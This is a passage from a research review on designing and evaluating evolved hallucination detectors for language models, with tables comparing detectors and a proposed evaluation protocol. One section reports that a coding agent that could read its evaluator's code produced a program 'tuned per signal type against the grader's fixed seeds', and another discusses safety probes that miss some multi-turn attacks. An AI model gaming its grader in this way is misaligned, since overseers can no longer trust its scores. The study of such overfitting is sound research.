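| Evo-Anth-30 | 54.5 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 90.1 | 37.4 | 32.8 |
| Sequence Probability | 54.4 | 79.1 | 80.5 | 89.9 | 36.6 | 32.7 |
| Evo-Anth-1 | 54.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 90.4 | 37.4 | 32.7 |
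| Evo-Anth-15 | 53.7 | 74.6 | 79.1 | 90.1 | 36.5 | 32.7 |
| Mean token entropy | 53.7 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 88.4 | 38.6 | 32.6 |
| Evo-Gpt-1 | 52.5 | 67.7 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 37.8 | 32.2 |
| Evo-Gpt-3 | 50.4 | 70.9 | 68.5 | 86.0 | 34.9 | 31.5 |

The five Claude detectors in the study's full table average between 53.7 and 54.5, and the eight from gpt-oss-120B between 50.4 and 54.4. The top two gpt-oss detectors, Evo-Gpt-7 and Evo-Gpt-9, barely differ from Sequence Probability. Performance on claims was a poor predictor of performance in this test. Evo-Anth-30 had the lowest claim average of the five Claude detectors but has the highest average here. Evo-Gpt-3 beat Sequence Probability on claims but ranks last of all 20 methods here.

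These figures are probably not the normalized ratio that the study defines. Attention Score, which is close to chance in many other tests, gets 87.5 on GSM8K, while random rejection should score about zero on the normalized ratio. In their paper on RAUQ, Vazhentsev and colleagues report normalized scores for Sequence Probability on the same Llama model of only 0.41 on question answering, 0.38 on translation and 0.18 on summarization. The central study's figures look more like the average quality of the outputs that remain, which would be 67.5 in our example instead of 0.75. The two would be easy to mix up because LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area* uses the name "prr_0.5" for the area under the rejection curve.

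If this inference is right, small gaps in the table can correspond to larger differences in PRR. For example, if Llama answers 65 percent of MMLU questions correctly, we calculate that a perfect ranking would score about 86. Sequence Probability's 75.8 would then be a PRR of 0.51, and each point in the table would correspond to about 0.05 PRR. The detectors rank in the same order on any single dataset under both scales, but their order by average could change, because the table's averages give a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of BLEU.

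### Why do the claim detectors lose ground?

Seleznyov and colleagues suggest two reasons for the limited transfer. The search rewarded programs for separating true claims from false ones, whereas these tasks require finer distinctions, such as between a fair summary and a good one. The outputs in these tasks can also be much longer than claims.

Neither reason fits the results by dataset well. Evo-Gpt-1 trails Sequence Probability most on BaBI, by 11.4 points, and on CoQA, by 7.4. Both datasets have short answers, and BaBI's are either right or wrong. On translation, where quality is a matter of degree, Evo-Gpt-1 and three of the five Claude detectors beat Sequence Probability.

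All five Claude detectors also lead on GSM8K, which has the longest outputs, with scores of 90.1 to 90.4 against 89.9. This lead could be luck, because we estimate a standard error of just under a point for one score, based on the 1,319 test problems that Vazhentsev and colleagues used for RAUQ. The error in a difference between two detectors would be smaller. Still, there is no sign that long outputs hurt the Claude detectors.

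We suspect that short answers cause trouble in two other ways. First, a program that compares early tokens with late ones has few tokens to compare. Second, a correlation computed from two points is 1 or −1 unless their values are equal, so Evo-Gpt-3 can do little more than sort two-token answers into two groups. For a one-token answer, the correlation is undefined.

The other problem is length, because Sequence Probability rises with every extra token and a wordy answer tends to score lower on exact match or F1 even when it is correct. Perplexity, which removes the effect of length, scores 76.3 on CoQA, 4.2 points below Sequence Probability. Part of Sequence Probability's strength here may therefore come from the kind of length bias that Santilli and colleagues found in other evaluations.

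### Programs evolved on CoQA and SAMSum

The team also ran new searches with gpt-oss-120B, ranking candidates on training data from CoQA and SAMSum. Every other entry in the results is a standard method or a claim detector, so these searches must have produced SP×ExpectedRank and SP×MeanEntropy, which multiply Sequence Probability by a second quantity. The study does not specify which program came from which dataset.

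If two answers both have a Sequence Probability score of 6 but mean entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, SP×MeanEntropy would give them scores of 3 and 9. Expected rank is probably the average place of a token in the model's list of candidates, weighted by probability, so it would also grow as the model becomes less certain.

Both programs average 54.6, level with RAUQ, and have the practical advantage of not needing the attention maps that RAUQ uses. They lead Sequence Probability by only 0.2 points. If the figures are average quality, a gain of 0.2 points in accuracy means one more correct answer in every 500 the system gives. The study reports no confidence intervals for this test.

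On CoQA, the better of the two programs beats Sequence Probability by 0.1 points, and on SAMSum by 0.2. The gains are unexpectedly larger on translation, which neither search used, at 0.5 to 1.4 points for each language pair. The published average counts every language pair separately, so translation supplies four of its ten scores. If each of the eight datasets counts once, the averages are 58.8 for Sequence Probability, 58.7 for RAUQ, and 59.0 and 58.9 for the two evolved programs. Sequence Probability is then slightly ahead of RAUQ and at most 0.15 points behind the evolved programs.

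Mean token entropy has the best score on all four language pairs, which probably explains why multiplying by it helps there. The search found a sensible compromise between two known formulas. SP×MeanEntropy scores between them in seven of the ten columns of the full table and beats both on GSM8K and SAMSum. Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that the framework can adapt to new tasks, but the programs it has produced so far are about as good as the standard formulas on these tasks.

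### How much depends on the scored model?

The claim benchmark gives some idea of how detectors might perform on another scored model. Vazhentsev and colleagues ran it on Llama, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini, fitting the trained detectors separately for each. The table shows average ROC-AUC over the nine claim datasets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 77.7 | 72.8 | 69.5 |
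| Prompted verdicts | 74.7 | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| Sequence Probability | 71.6 | 69.0 | 66.4 |
| Mass Mean Probe | 71.4 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 71.1 | 53.0 | 73.1 |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | 69.8 | 67.1 | 48.6 |
| Perplexity | 68.6 | 67.3 | 66.6 |

INTRA, the trained detector that combines hidden states from several layers, ranks first on Llama and Ministral but fourth on Phi-4-mini. Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains on the contrast between true and false statements, is nearly useless on Ministral but ranks second on Phi-4-mini. Claim-Conditioned Probability, which is designed to exclude uncertainty about wording and topic, performs worse than chance on Phi-4-mini.

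For each of the three models, we ranked the 16 retrieval-free methods that the benchmark tested on all of them. The Spearman correlation between the rankings is 0.67 for Llama and Ministral, 0.74 for Llama and Phi-4-mini, and only 0.23 for Ministral and Phi-4-mini. The simplest formulas changed rank less than many other methods. Sequence Probability ranks fourth on Llama, fourth on Ministral and eighth on Phi-4-mini, where perplexity is marginally better.

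RAUQ is closer to an evolved program because someone has to choose a constant, which balances a token's own confidence against a signal from the previous token. Its inventors used 0.2 for base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and 0.9 for instruction-tuned ones. For the tuned models, they also measured confidence by entropy instead of probability. The two measures gave almost the same average PRR on the Llama base model (0.388 and 0.391), but entropy did better on the tuned version (0.400 against 0.367).

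With the same constant for every model, RAUQ had the best average on base models from several developers (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Falcon). But its performance on a single dataset could still drop sharply from one model to another. On TruthfulQA, its PRR was 0.364 with Llama and −0.020 with Qwen, which is slightly worse than random rejection.

The search chose all of Evo-Anth-1's weights using Llama's numbers, and their balance can shift if a new model changes the scale of some features but not others. Take an invented program that adds a claim's average surprise to the position of its most surprising token, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

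| Claim | Average surprise | Position | Score | Score if surprise is 1.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.05 |

The program ranks B as more doubtful on the first model and A as more doubtful on the second. Average surprise alone would rank A as more doubtful on both. Models also divide words into tokens differently, so a program with position weights may emphasize different words on a new model.

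Someone checking claims can avoid this problem by keeping Llama as the scored model, whichever model wrote the claims. Detection is not always best when the scored model is the one that wrote the text. Llama wrote the texts behind Wild Hallucinations, but Sequence Probability scores 72.2 there with Ministral and 70.0 with Llama. Someone who needs a different scored model could keep the program's features and refit the weights on labelled claims.

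Testing the existing weights on Ministral and Phi-4-mini would take little compute. At the speeds Vazhentsev and colleagues measured for Ministral, one pass over the benchmark's 52,668 claims would take about 26 minutes on an A100, or about 74 minutes if the program also needs entropies.

### Dialogue and tool use

No published study appears to have repeated the detector search or tested its programs with another scored model, in open-ended dialogue, or in systems that use tools. Work on agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task, has so far used simpler scores. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Sequence Probability, perplexity and mean token entropy on Qwen3-80B as it carried out simulated household tasks. At each step, the model wrote reasoning and then chose an action. GPT-5.2 judged 856 of 2,411 steps to be wrong.

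| Score | ROC-AUC on the action | ROC-AUC on the reasoning | PRR on the action | PRR on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 71.0 | 59.6 | 0.424 | 0.168 |
| Sequence Probability | 70.4 | 68.2 | 0.417 | 0.279 |
| Perplexity | 68.4 | 61.6 | 0.399 | 0.193 |

The ROC-AUC of mean token entropy is 11.4 points lower when it scores the reasoning instead of the action, while the three formulas differ by only 2.6 points on the actions. Anyone applying an evolved detector to an agent would therefore have to choose carefully which text to score.

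Piatrashyn and colleagues then used the scores to decide when a larger model should take over a step. Qwen3-80B alone completed 68.3 percent of the tasks. The success rate rose to 77.0 percent when GPT-5.2 took over randomly chosen steps, and to 80.8 percent when it took over steps with high perplexity. Most of the improvement came from the larger model's help, and choosing the steps by perplexity added about four points.

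## Can the evaluation loop be built to favour transfer?

Seleznyov and colleagues ranked every candidate on PopQA alone, so a program could get worse on all other kinds of claim without losing fitness. Other researchers have included several kinds of data, or deliberately shifted data, in the evaluation. None of them evolved hallucination detectors, but their results suggest how to design a search for detectors that transfer better.

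### Probes that must work on long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a search at Google DeepMind for activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states. The probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Training them on very long prompts is expensive, so the researchers wanted a design that could be trained on short prompts and still work on prompts of up to a million tokens.

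AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and produced about 2,500 variants. The probe gives each token a learned weight, much as INTRA does, and averages the tokens' scores. The evaluator trained each variant on short prompts and measured its errors on other prompts, including long ones. Fitness depended on the largest of five weighted error rates.

The table shows how this works, using the paper's weights and final test results. We did the multiplication, and we assume the third error refers to harmless questions about security.

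| Error | Weight | Attention probe | Weighted | Evolved probe | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 200 | 0.3% | 0.60 | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| False alarms on long prompts | 40 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 1.7% | 0.69 |
| False alarms on security questions | 6.7 | 10.1% | 0.67 | 5.4% | 0.36 |
| Missed short attacks | 4 | 10.0% | 0.40 | 9.7% | 0.39 |
| Missed long attacks | 4 | 87.9% | 3.52 | 4.8% | 0.19 |

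With these numbers, the attention probe's fitness depends entirely on the long attacks it misses. A variant that improved everything else would score no better. (The paper's main text says that false alarms on long prompts did not count towards fitness, while its appendix gives them the weight of 40.)

The attention probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all the tokens, so enough harmless text can outweigh a harmful request. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request each get 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Those ten have 99.7 percent of the total weight in a prompt of 100 tokens, but only about 3 percent in a prompt of 900,000.

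Kramár and colleagues tested two of the evolved designs, and both replace the average with a maximum, so one suspicious token can raise the score however long the prompt is. The earlier design also learns how much each attention head should count. The later one uses the minimum as well as the maximum, adds gates that scale each token's features, and penalizes large weights during training. Using a maximum risks false alarms on long harmless prompts, because they contain more tokens that could trigger one. One hand-designed probe that used a maximum flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts.

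The later design, the evolved probe in the table, reduced the weighted test error from 3.53 to 2.53 percent. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did slightly better, at 2.38 percent, but its training cost 22 times as much.

This is good evidence that adding a shift to the fitness helps with that shift, but weaker evidence of transfer to shifts the search never used. The fitness did not include conversations in which the harmful intent emerges over several turns. On those, the evolved probe still missed 32 percent of attacks, compared with 36 percent for the attention probe, a difference of only about ten test conversations.

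The error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. When they resampled these results, the evolved probe beat the attention probe more than 96 percent of the time, but it was about even with their best hand-designed probe (49 to 51). These comparisons leave out some uncertainty because they account for variation between starting points but not for the limited number of test prompts. Across all designs, picking the best starting point lowered test error by an average of 0.8 points, almost as much as the evolved design's one-point gain.

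The ranking also depends on how errors are weighted. When another analysis counted missed attacks a fifth as much, the attention probe had a slightly lower overall error than the evolved one (0.94 against 0.96 percent), even though it missed 92 percent of the long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues think that a large early improvement came mostly from lucky starting points, so they began training each candidate several times to reduce the effect of luck. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect probe by the measure they used during the search, but we calculate that it closed 28 percent by the final measure.

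They still call distribution shift a difficult problem because no method was best on every kind of input. Better designs largely solved the problem of length, but broad generalization also required varied training data.

This search is the closest in this section to detector design. A probe turns a model's activations into one score, and the important words can be anywhere in the text. However, the evaluator fitted new weights for every candidate, whereas a scoring program already contains its weights. The closest task to hallucination detection was TruthfulQA, on which the evolved probe had a median ROC-AUC of 95 and the attention probe 94. Its training and test questions came from the same source, so the result doesn't measure transfer.

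### Fitness measured outside the training range

An activation function is a small formula that a neural network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write new activation functions in Python. The evaluator put each candidate into small networks that learned polynomials, waves and physics formulas. It trained the networks on inputs from one range, such as 0 to 0.5, and based the candidate's fitness only on their error in a different range, such as 0.5 to 1.

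The researchers then tried the best functions in larger networks on standard tasks. CLRS-30 tests whether a network that has learned an algorithm on small problems can apply it to larger ones. ImageNet tests image recognition, with no deliberate difference between the training and test images.

| Function | Error on the search's shifted data (× 1,000) | CLRS-30 score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
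| Turbulent (evolved) | 29.8 | 83.3 | 61.0 |
| GELU-Sinc (evolved) | 68.7 | 88.7 | 73.9 |
| GELU (existing) | 78.8 | 87.4 | 74.5 |
| ReLU (starting point) | 93.1 | 86.2 | 73.5 |

Turbulent has by far the lowest error on the search's own data and the worst results on both real tasks. GELU-Sinc multiplies the GELU function by a wave that fades as the input moves away from zero. It beat GELU by 1.3 points on CLRS-30 and by 1.8 on a task about molecules with unfamiliar structures, but scored 0.6 points lower on ImageNet. Vitvitskyi and colleagues singled it out after testing ten functions on the real tasks, and their table has no error bars, so some of its advantage may be luck.

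A shifted test no longer measures transfer once a search has optimized against it for long enough. The most extreme failures came late in the search, from functions that used statistics of the whole batch of data instead of transforming each number separately. They fitted the shifted synthetic data extremely well but did badly on images, and some ran out of memory.

Activation functions and scoring programs are both short formulas with constants that the search model chose. They differ in use because a network can adjust its weights to suit an activation function. One lesson that carries over directly is that an evaluator should give a scoring program one claim at a time, so that the program cannot use statistics of the whole dataset.

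### A second search for hard cases

In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) change the test data during the search. Their main example is bin packing, which FunSearch also worked on. A language model evolves the packing rules. Every five generations, a second search, which uses no language model, looks for a mix of item sizes on which the current best rule wastes the most bins. The evaluator adds this mix to its test data and rescores all the stored rules. A parameter, ε, limits how far a new mix may move from the original data. The second search uses less than a fifth of the total computing time.

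Under the theory behind RAISE, a rule's fitness should be its worst result. Liu and colleagues used the average instead, because a single odd case can otherwise determine which rules survive.

The rules were tested on five types of item-size distribution that differed from the training data. EoH is an ordinary evolutionary search, and EoH-S is a version that uses more varied data. Best fit is the standard rule that FunSearch started from.

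| Method | Data used for scoring during the search | Bins above the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| EoH | 5 fixed sets of items | 4.78% |
| Best fit | None | 1.95% |
| EoH-S | 128 varied sets | 1.83% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 5 sets plus hard cases | 2.86% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 5 sets plus hard cases | 1.67% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 5 sets plus hard cases | 2.02% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 5 sets plus hard cases | 1.93% |

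The ordinary search did much worse than the simple rule it was meant to improve on, as several gpt-oss-120B detectors did against Sequence Probability. Every version of RAISE did much better than EoH. But the headline result, 1.67 percent, is the best of four settings, and Liu and colleagues appear to have compared them on the test distributions. The four settings average 2.12 percent, slightly worse than best fit.

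It is also unclear how much the limit on hard cases matters. Across all problem sizes, the full system used 1.95 percent extra bins, compared with 3.60 percent for a version without the second search. Skipping the step that moves hard cases back within the limit raised the figure to 5.96 percent, but removing the check on the limit raised it only to 2.01 percent. The last two changes sound similar, so random variation between runs may explain part of the difference. On job scheduling and vehicle routing, RAISE improved on EoH by about 1 percent at most.

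This method is harder to apply to hallucinations because each new claim needs a true-or-false label, whereas software can generate new items and count the bins. Existing claims could instead be edited without changing whether they are true, for example by adding neutral words before or after the key fact. A second search could then search a list of such edits for those that most reduce the best current detector's performance. Each edit would require running the claims through Llama again. At about 30 milliseconds per claim, this would take less than three minutes for all of PopQA, or longer if the programs also use entropy. The equivalent of ε would be a rule that edited claims must still read like something a person might write.

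### Hiding the evaluator

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters that a search can read the evaluator's code. The task was to write a program that removes noise from signals, and the evaluator scored each program on five fixed signals. The experiment covered the team's own system, EvoTrias, and two versions of CORAL, one with a single coding agent running the search and one with four. Each system ran three times with access to the evaluator's code and three times without.

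Ai and colleagues then scored the final programs on 25 new signals of the same five types and on 20 shifted signals that included new types of signal and noise.

| System | Evaluator's code | Original signals | New signals, same types | Shifted signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Visible | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Visible | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
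| CORAL, four agents | Hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Visible | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

Access raised the score on the original signals by an average of 0.093. The advantage shrank to 0.052 on new signals of the same types (our calculation) and to 0.009 on shifted ones. One program written with access identified which of the five types it had received and applied a filter made for that type. Its code includes a comment that the settings were "tuned per signal type against the grader's fixed seeds". The program scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the shifted ones.

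Hiding the evaluator's code did not always help. The single-agent version of CORAL did better by 0.066 on shifted signals when it could read the code, perhaps because the code helped it understand the task. With three runs per setting, the difference could also be luck, since the same system's scores had a standard deviation of 0.059 in another set of three runs. The clearest benefit of hiding the code was that the original score better predicted performance on new signals.

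Signal filtering resembles hallucination detection less than probing does, but the risk is similar because both tasks use a fixed sample to represent a much larger range of cases. The detector search's prompt, as described, leaves out the claims, but naming the dataset could still reveal too much. A search model trained on text about PopQA might write detectors that rely on its answers being short, or that assume the answers come last in a claim. Ai and colleagues give the search the goal and the scoring rule but withhold the code and test cases, and a detector search could do the same.

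### A protocol for hallucination detectors

These results suggest giving each data source only one role in the search. We propose the protocol below, which nobody has tested on detectors.

| Role | Possible sources | How researchers use the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Search | PopQA, Common Claims, Companies, Wild Hallucinations | To rank every candidate |
| Selection | UHead, CounterFact | To choose one finished program |
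| Final test | AVeriTeC, X-Fact and at least one new source | To report the result, once |

The four search sources differ in who wrote the claims, how regular the sentences are and how the labels were produced. A program that exploits the quirks of one labelling method should therefore gain on only one source.

Researchers should hold out whole sources instead of a random tenth of each, because a random tenth has the same quirks as the rest. *PARALLAX* (2026), which tested 22 detection methods on 6 text collections and 12 models, makes the related point that with only one or two benchmarks, a real signal looks the same as overfitting to those benchmarks.

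The evaluator should compute ROC-AUC separately for each source. If it pooled claims across sources, a program could score well by recognizing which source a claim came from, just as it could on PopQA by recognizing the type of question.

The next choice is how to combine the sources. Here are three invented detectors, with their gains over Sequence Probability in ROC-AUC points:

| Detector | Short answers | Template sentences | Long texts | Average gain | Worst gain |
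|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | +1 | −6 | +1.3 | −6 |
| B | +8 | +10 | −5 | +4.3 | −5 |
| C | +3 | +3 | +2 | +2.7 | +2 |

A search that used only short answers would select A. Ranking by average gain would put B first, because its large gain on templates outweighs its loss on long texts. Ranking by worst gain would put C first, because it is the only detector that improves on Sequence Probability for all three kinds of claims. B is still the better choice for someone whose claims are a similar mixture of the three kinds, while C is safer for someone who doesn't know what kind to expect.

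The worst case should be the smallest gain over a baseline, not the lowest raw score. If X-Fact were one of the sources, it would decide most rankings by raw score, because almost every method is close to guessing on it. The two measures rank the two Claude detectors with published scores for each dataset differently. Evo-Anth-1 has the better average, and its lowest raw score is also higher (53 against 51, both on X-Fact). But its worst result relative to Sequence Probability, on Wild Hallucinations, is one point lower than Evo-Anth-15's worst, so the smallest gain would favour Evo-Anth-15. One point between rounded scores is too little to show that Evo-Anth-15 is more robust.

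We would rank programs by average gain during the search and use worst gain only to choose the final one, because Liu and colleagues found that worst-case ranking can be unstable. A search compares about a thousand programs, so an unlucky score on one small source could eliminate a good one. Few programs remain at the final selection, so researchers can look at each result and its error bar.

In outline, a run would go like this:

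1. Store Llama's internal numbers for the search claims, along with versions of some claims that have neutral words added before or after the key fact.
2. Tell the search model the scoring rule and the available inputs, but not the names of the sources, the claims or the labels.
3. Score each program one claim at a time in a separate process, and rank programs by their average gain over the search sources.
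4. Choose one program by its worst gain on the selection sources, then freeze its code.
5. Run the frozen program and Sequence Probability on the final test sources, and publish both results for every source.

If researchers change the program after a disappointing final result, they have used the test sources for selection and need new ones to test the next version. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking extra measures that the search does not optimize, and they improved their own setup by finding out why those measures lagged. This kind of diagnosis should use the selection sources rather than the final test sources.

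### What the protocol would cost

Labelling takes the most resources. We estimate that 1,000 claims, half of them false, give a standard error of about 1.6 points for a ROC-AUC near 70. Reducing this to 0.8 points takes about 4,000 claims per source, or 16,000 for four search sources. Common Claims and Wild Hallucinations are each large enough already, and PopQA is too if researchers combine its splits, but Companies has only 1,200 claims. The standard error of the difference between two detectors' scores is usually smaller, so fewer claims might be enough to rank programs.

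Computing costs would rise less. The search model would write the same number of programs, so a run with Sonnet 4.5 would still cost about $50. Testing each program on four sources instead of one would take longer, but the tests would still use stored numbers. Researchers could run the search four times for roughly $200, leaving out a different source each time and testing the resulting programs on it.

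The protocol also leaves only two unseen datasets for the final test, AVeriTeC and X-Fact, down from eight in the central study. AVeriTeC is small, and X-Fact barely separates good detectors from bad ones. Neither is fresh, because researchers have already published detector results on both, so the final test needs at least one new source. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that groups hallucination datasets by type of task, could supply candidates, though someone might first have to split longer answers into atomic claims.

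Accuracy on familiar claims could fall too. Extra weight on late tokens helps on PopQA, but a search that also includes long texts may drop that weighting. Someone who checks only short, PopQA-style answers could get a better detector from the single-source search.

More varied sources would not guarantee transfer to kinds of claim that the search leaves out. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of the detectors it tested did better than chance on data from other distributions, though it does not rule out better ones. In our plan, all the search sources are in English, and Llama is the only scored model. Nothing in the search would therefore favour a program that also works in Portuguese or with Ministral, and X-Fact would test only whether it works in Portuguese.
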